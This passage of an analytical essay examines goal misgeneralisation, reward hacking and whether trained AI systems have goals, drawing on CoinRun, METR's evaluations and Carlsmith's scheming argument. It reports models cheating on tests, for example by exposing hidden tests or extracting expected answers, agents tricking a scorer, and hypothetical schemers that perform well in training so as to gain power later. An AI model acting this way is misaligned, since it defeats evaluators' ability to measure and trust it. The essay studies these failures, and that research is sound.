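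In another of their examples, an agent earned rewards for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first, every improvement in its cutting raised its reward, so updates based on past rewards favoured faster cutting right up to the point where it became harmful. The agent soon cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some.

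The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example conversations in which it asked for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" The weights didn't change during this test, so the mistake came from the examples in the prompt, which fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first".

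Shah and colleagues designed many of these cases to show the problem, so the cases don't reveal how common it is in practice.

### How many counterexamples are enough?

The 2% that helped in CoinRun is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as counterexamples become rarer. Suppose the total reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and the intended and unintended goals conflict on a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training only gets within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, this agent is an acceptable result of training.

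This argument shows only that the failure is possible, but it did happen in the experiments. In two of three maze games, ordinary training produced the unintended behaviour until about 10% of the levels were counterexamples. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between its reward and the best possible reward on that level. A second program searches for such levels and makes them more common in training. In theory, an agent whose regret is below ε on every available level is within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of those levels.

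The results depended on the search and on how well the program could estimate regret. In the maze where the goal was cheese that usually lay in one corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were counterexamples. The most flexible search, given the exact best reward for each level, worked even when counterexamples made up only one level in 100,000, the smallest share tested. When the best reward had to be estimated, the same search did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The method also requires a way to generate levels where the two goals conflict and a reward that is correct on them. If nobody has thought of the situation that causes the conflict, there may be no such levels for the search to find.

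The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

The agents chose quite consistently. The researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, and could then predict which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result with the yellow gem. Which feature matters more therefore seems to depend on the details of the images and training, and may be hard to predict.

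The agents often kept their preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that no longer earned any reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned much less about the new object's other feature, an effect Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the two stages could substantially change the final preferences. Like Liu's networks, the agents retained traces of earlier training after succeeding at the latest task.

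### Scoring well without doing the task

In CoinRun, the reward was right but the training levels were too narrow. Reward hacking is different because the objective itself rewards the wrong behaviour. A system can then score well without doing the intended task, and a better optimiser can make the outcome worse.

It isn't always clear which problem has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained too few harmful requests to separate "be informative" from "be informative unless that causes harm", which would make this goal misgeneralisation. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model did what its objective rewarded.

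Reward hacking learned on one task may also affect behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025. Brown and Young cite that study among several that found unexpected and often worrying behaviour in advanced models, particularly after further training on new objectives.

A finished model can also score well on a test in ways the testers did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model included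 code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
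| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally uses the first method but does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and estimates above 270 hours are far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. The wording of the prompts and instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

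This result comes from an evaluation, which didn't change the model's weights and doesn't show what in its training led to the cheating. But if a training program used the same scores and the cheating went undetected, its updates would strengthen whatever had produced the successful exploits, just as they would for honest solutions.

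## Whether learned systems have goals

The CoinRun agent seemed to want to reach the end of the level. Whether it did matters for predicting its behavior, because an agent with a goal should look for a new route when the old one stops working, while one with only a habit will keep repeating the old route.

We first have to decide whose goal we mean. In CoinRun, it could be that of the designers, the training process, the trained agent or one of the agent's parts. The designers wanted an agent that collects coins. The training process raised the average reward, which depended only on coins. The trained agent ran right even when the coin was elsewhere. Within the agent, the critic assigned the highest value to the end wall, while the actor ran past it. Calling the coin the goal is therefore accurate for the designers and roughly accurate for the training process, but it predicts the agent's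 behaviour badly. Calling the end wall the goal fits the critic but not the actor.

### The process and its products

Biologists face the same problem with evolution. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, separates the claim that natural selection acts as if it were maximising something from the claim that the organisms it produces do. Either can be true without the other. Suppose two animals have three offspring each if both cooperate and one each if neither does, but if only one cheats, it has five and the cooperator has none. An animal has more offspring by cheating, whatever the other does, so cheats take over and average offspring fall from three to one, even though every animal is doing the best it can.

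It is hard to say what natural selection or organisms would be maximising. Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem seemed to show that selection always raises average fitness, but later interpreters found that this holds only if the environment, including the rest of the population, stays fixed. Organisms are usually said to maximise inclusive fitness, which also counts effects on relatives. An animal gains inclusive fitness by giving up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more, because each of the sister's offspring counts half as much as its own. But as Paternotte explains, the result that organisms approximately maximise inclusive fitness assumes that such costs and benefits simply add up.

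In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its traits have unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to a single overall end. Genes that spread at their carrier's expense violate this condition. Okasha finds much less justification for treating evolution itself as an agent.

A symmetric Hopfield network has a simple kind of unity, because every flip lowers the same energy function. The CoinRun agent has less, because its actor and critic learned different objectives. A language model may lack unity too, since developers train it to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and often keep its answers short, and these aims can conflict.

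Elster grants that natural selection can "to some extent simulate intentionality", since its solutions are often close to those an engineer would choose. He denies that it has intentions, because it can neither wait nor use indirect strategies. A biologist may therefore assume, until someone shows otherwise, that a trait is better than small variations on it, but not that it is the best possible trait. With people, Elster assumes by default that they will find the best solution, so a failure to do so needs explaining.

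Elster did not offer this as a general test for goals, but we can use it as one. A Hopfield network with fixed weights fails because it never makes a flip that raises its energy. The CoinRun agent makes many unrewarded moves before it reaches a coin, but learned habits could produce those moves without any choice between a smaller gain now and a larger one later. A language model can write out a plan that accepts an early loss and revise it when the facts change, so it is the best candidate of the three. Its ability to plan does not mean that the updates that produced it had foresight.

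Richard Watson uses a related ability, delayed gratification, to compare wholes with their parts. His 2024 essay *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* measures how well a system resolves conflicts between its parts, and whether it can temporarily increase conflict to reach a better arrangement. A Hopfield network with fixed weights can do no more than its units, which each just follow their current input. After Hebbian learning changes the connections, the network can pass through states that are worse by its original energy and end in a better one. The units still follow the same rule, so the new ability lies in the connections and belongs to the network as a whole.

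Watson's account fits the other two systems, a CoinRun agent and a language model, less well. Both can do more than any of their units, but an outside program trained them on a score for the whole system, so that ability is partly due to the program. It also isn't obvious what would count as a conflict between two units in the middle of a language model.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on predicting a system's behaviour. An observer takes the intentional stance towards a system by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable in this way, whatever the system's history or inner workings.

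Dennett's intentional stance does poorly on the four-unit Hopfield network. If the network wanted low energy, it should end in a global minimum, but half of random starts end in a local minimum with higher energy. The update rule already predicts every flip correctly, so attributing a goal to the network doesn't improve the predictions. The stance works better on the CoinRun agent. Assuming that the agent wants the coin predicted nearly everything it did in training but failed when the coin was moved, while assuming that it wants to go right worked in both settings. By Dennett's test, the agent therefore has something like a goal, but the two candidates could only be told apart by moving the coin.

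*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating AI systems as agents is good evidence that they are agents. It also notes that a language model may respond inconsistently to different users or prompts, which counts against its having stable beliefs and desires. One answer is that the prompt supplies much of the goal. On this view, the system to describe as an agent is the model together with its prompt, and its goals may last no longer than the conversation.

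Keshet (2026) rejects the whole approach in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He argues that probabilities learned from data fully characterise a language model's operation, that its apparent intentionality is derived rather than its own, and that picking outputs at random from those probabilities isn't choosing. The point about probabilities doesn't rule out goals, because a complete low-level description of a brain would not show that its owner has none. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which he says requires an agent to stand behind its statements as commitments, but a mouse could have the goal of finding cheese without meeting that standard.

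*AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends nearly the opposite view for language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with written records of beliefs and plans. It argues that such systems can have beliefs and desires according to many accounts of these states. For example, some philosophers hold that thought takes place in an inner language, which for a language agent would be English. Psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the details of human psychology, might not agree. A written goal is weak evidence that the program has that goal unless the text affects what the program does, which researchers can check by changing the text.

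### Functions without goals

Other accounts start from history, which Dennett's test leaves out. According to the selected-effects theory, a heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make noise, since hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction, which happens when it fails to do what hearts were selected for.

The philosopher Justin Garson extends the theory to learning in the brain. In his version, a trait can gain a function by outlasting its rivals as well as by reproducing more, so a synapse that survives competition with its neighbours can have a function. The theory needs some limit of this kind, because a thing can persist through its effects without having a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a well-known example of a leak in a gas hose that has no function but persists because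 the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who allows both natural selection and learning from feedback to create functions.

Hebbian learning in a Hopfield network fails this test, because Hebb's rule changes a connection regardless of whether the network's state is good. Strong connections do reinforce themselves, but that is more like the leak than the heart. If the connections have a function, it probably comes from whoever built the network to solve a problem.

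In CoinRun, the weights that make the agent run right survived training because running right led to coins. Their function is therefore to get coins, and they fail at it when the coin is elsewhere. By Dennett's test, however, the agent succeeds at going right. These two accounts are compatible because the first explains why training preserved the behaviour and the second describes what the agent will do next. We need both to call the case goal misgeneralisation.

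Features in a language model have functions in the same sense, since training preserved them because they improved predictions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Grindrod, based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, that the model's words also have meaning because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The paper replies that even if Grindrod is right, the model might not use the mapping intentionally, so the argument can't establish that the model has mental states.

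### Why reinforcement learning might be different

A heart has a function but pursues no goal, so having a goal must require something more than having a function. Butlin proposes that it depends on the kind of feedback a system learns from. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, which says that a system acts when it has learned to connect an internal state to a behaviour, partly because that state tracks something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets it, because training connected the activity that tracks pandas to the label "panda", but Butlin thinks that AlexNet plainly pursues no goal.

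AlexNet was trained by supervised learning. After each image, it received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which image came next. In reinforcement learning, an output changes the next input, and the learner receives only a reward, which may depend on outputs it produced much earlier. Butlin concludes that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to over a whole episode.

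This definition of an agent excludes some systems that seem to qualify. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent either, because it hasn't learned. A reinforcement learner remains an agent after its weights stop changing, because its history still explains its outputs.

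A Hopfield network has no goals by this standard, because it has no reward or episodes. The CoinRun agent does have a goal, which is to get more reward. A language model trained only to predict text has no goals, because its predictions never affect its next training input. This is still true when the training signal prepares a transformer for later words, because that signal adjusts the model's internal computations, not its choice of words.

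The verdict is less clear for models trained further by reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes one answer and people rate it. If each word counts as an output, earlier words change the input for later ones, so the model can learn to choose words for their consequences. If the whole answer counts as one output, there is no later input for it to change, and the task resembles the slot machines. When a model trains on long tasks with tools, its actions change its later inputs whichever way we count outputs, so the case that it has goals in Butlin's sense is much stronger.

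The most awkward consequence of Butlin's account is that two networks could do the same thing in every situation while only one of them has a goal. He says that a network trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner would not be an agent, yet the two could end up with exactly the same weights. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history, and he argues that accounts based only on what happens at the moment of acting have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a system that learned Atari games by Q-learning. Accepting this dependence is reasonable because it lets him explain where standards of success come from. It makes his notion of agency a poor guide to what a system will do next, although he didn't design it for that.

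### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it may produce a network that is one too. That network's own objective could differ from the loss it was trained on, even if both favour the same behaviour on the training data.

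A Hopfield network lowers its energy without representing it, so it is more like the bottle cap than a learned optimiser. The CoinRun agent's actor doesn't search through moves and compare the critic's estimates while it plays, so the agent can misgeneralise without being a learned optimiser. The Sokoban network comes closer to being one, because it extends several routes and suppresses the weaker ones. A language model can list options in its written reasoning and compare them with a stated aim, though that aim may come from the prompt and not from training.

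One objection is that trained networks may be large collections of habits, with no single objective. Hubinger and colleagues' strongest reply is that a network needs more habits as situations multiply, while a short search procedure can cover many situations without a separate rule for each. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour search. The Sokoban results partly support this, but they do not show that such a network would apply one objective outside the game.

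### Do trained systems pursue reward?

If reinforcement learning produces a system with a goal, reward seems the obvious candidate. Alex Turner disputed this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The update in a simple form of reinforcement learning shows why:

Δθ = η · R · ∇ ln π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the agent assigned to the action it took, and R is the reward that followed, which scales the change to the weights. The formula does not give the agent a representation of reward or a desire for it. Turner claims that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which could be about coins, walls or anything else.

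Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for each piece of litter it picks up, and could get 1,000 by pressing a button on the device that supplies its rewards. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button, the robot has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing it during a million actions of training. The large reward almost certainly never enters an update, so training never strengthens the tendency to press the button. The robot may even learn that the button exists without becoming inclined to press it.

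One good reply is that some systems do pursue reward, because they choose actions by the reward they predict. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps tables estimating what each action leads to and how much reward each state gives, then looks a fixed number of steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the most estimated reward. The other is about agents that train on thousands of different tasks. Litter matters in only a few of those tasks, but each one has a program that scores it. An agent that works out what the scoring program checks could do well on all of them, so it might learn "get a high score" as its substitute goal, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

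Investigators now have to judge the motives of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August report by METR and Redwood Research. The report concluded from the behaviour and reasoning of OpenAI's agents that they had tried to trick a test's scorer into accepting cheats. According to The Decoder, METR has also asked AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

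Evidence of score-seeking doesn't refute Turner, who allows that an agent might learn it, among many other things. But the evidence does mean that nobody can rule out score-seeking from the update rule alone. Turner's view is also compatible with Butlin's. Butlin uses reward to judge how well a system is doing, given its history, while Turner asks what the computations inside it are directed at. The CoinRun agent can fail by Butlin's standard while competently pursuing something else.

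### Counting goals

If reward doesn't determine which goal a system acquires, the number of possible goals of each kind might. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses "schemers", systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. A system that cares about its task needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well for now. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 goals lead to good performance and 990 of them do so through scheming. If training were equally likely to produce each one, the chance of a schemer would be 99%. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of this argument, in which the variety of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously.

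Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten categories, so there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them. A large enough network could produce any of these labellings while still classifying every training image correctly, and nearly all of them get only about 10% of the test images right. If we treated every labelling as equally likely, we would expect a trained network to score about 10%, but the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the true labels got most of the test images right.

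Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, respond that it should count weight settings or programs instead of patterns of behaviour. A simple pattern can correspond to far more weight settings than a complicated one, which would explain why networks generalise. Scheming might still account for a large share of the weight settings or programs. This correction is fair, but it makes the argument much weaker because nobody knows how to measure that share.

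It also leaves out the path training takes. Buckley and colleagues note that experience never fully determines what a system learns. Someone who has seen two white swans could conclude that all swans are white, or that the first two are white and the rest pink. The model a learning system ends up with also depends on its structure and history. In the earlier two-weight model, the starting point alone determined which perfect fit descent reached, so counting the fits would not have helped predict the result.

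Gradient descent's small steps seem to make scheming less likely. A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding that it is in training, and a policy of performing well to serve that goal. If these improve performance only when all three are present, gradient descent has no more guidance towards them than it has towards a parity over many bits.

But the abilities that scheming requires might each develop for other reasons. Long tasks reward planning, and knowing how AI systems are trained helps a system answer questions about them. Once those abilities exist, a small change in the system's goal might be enough to make it scheme. Carlsmith makes a related point about incremental training. If a great many goals would lead to scheming, one of them may lie close to the system's current goal. The number of such goals would then matter, but only those that training could easily reach would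 count. Each step towards one would still have to lower the loss, so training would not push a system towards scheming if it already performed perfectly for honest reasons.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate place where training could put any one of many goals. If goals are only a way to describe behaviour, there are no stored goals to count. The best reply is that scheming can also be described as behaviour, such as acting differently when nobody is watching. A network could learn that pattern whether or not it stores a goal anywhere. The dispute is then about how training generalises, which experiments can address more easily than counting can.

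### Tests for goals

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If turning left began to lead away from the cheese, a mouse that was after the cheese would learn to turn right. This test can expose a habit that only looks purposeful, because the habit would continue after its consequences changed. The answer depends on what we count as the system. A CoinRun agent with fixed weights doesn't adapt when the coin moves, but the agent together with its training process does, as happened when some training levels had coins in random places.

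MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that this definition gives only a yes or no answer and requires someone to label parts of the causal model by hand. They instead quantify Dennett's idea with maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

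Suppose a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the model of a cheese-seeking mouse is

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 its moves are random, and as β grows it almost never errs. Among all mice that get the cheese equally often, this model describes the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its success rate. The value that fits best here is β = 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.8. The score compares the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities with the same average for a coin toss:

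(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's position. The basic measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, although MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign would.

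The measure also accounts for how hard a goal is to reach. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues made the target area larger and calculated the score of the best strategy each time. The score for reaching the target fell, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was trying. When they used a program to find the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal predicted its moves better.

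In a Hopfield network, treat one unit as the mouse and the energy after its next update as the cheese. As long as its input isn't zero, the unit always takes the value with the lower energy, so it also scores 0.69. A system can therefore score high without foresight. In the CoinRun agent's training levels, the coin and the end of the level predict the same moves, so those levels can't distinguish the two goals. For a language model, choosing the text itself as the target is useless, because some goal will perfectly fit any fixed pattern of output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the measure shows how much evidence a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score may only reflect a poor choice of variables.

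Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness isn't an objective property and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. In a grid with no cheese, they argue, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. It's also unclear exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each of these can be split into more specific goals.

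That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. The score of zero for the grid without cheese correctly reflects a lack of evidence. Once someone has specified the environment and the goal, the score of 0.19 is a fact about how the mouse behaves. The point about competing descriptions is harder to answer. Experiments can distinguish between any two descriptions, for instance by offering the mouse a different food, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

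### What the tests find in language models

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which says nothing about its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully models use the abilities they have:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

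In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had an error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate one block's height as a separate task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. A model would score 0.75 if random choices gave 14 cm, full use of its abilities gave 18 cm and its actual towers reached 17 cm.

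Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still did not use its full abilities.

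The models dated from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers trained a model to finish quickly, stopping after one measurement could serve that goal instead.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such competing attractions by having GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, move through grids towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more maze-like, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

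The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one passed over a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. The goal in its prompt therefore doesn't fully explain its moves. The model's behavior resembles that of the reinforcement learning agent that collected keys it didn't need, but nobody had trained this model to fetch keys in these grids. It may have learned from ordinary text that keys are worth having.

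Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activity and recovered a map showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map helps distinguish a poor choice of move from a sensible move based on the wrong location for the goal. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and moves several steps ahead before it reasoned in writing, and more about the next move afterwards. A more direct test of whether the model is pursuing the goal would be to shift the goal on the internal map and see whether the model heads for the new location, much as Bush and colleagues redirected the Sokoban network by altering its plans.
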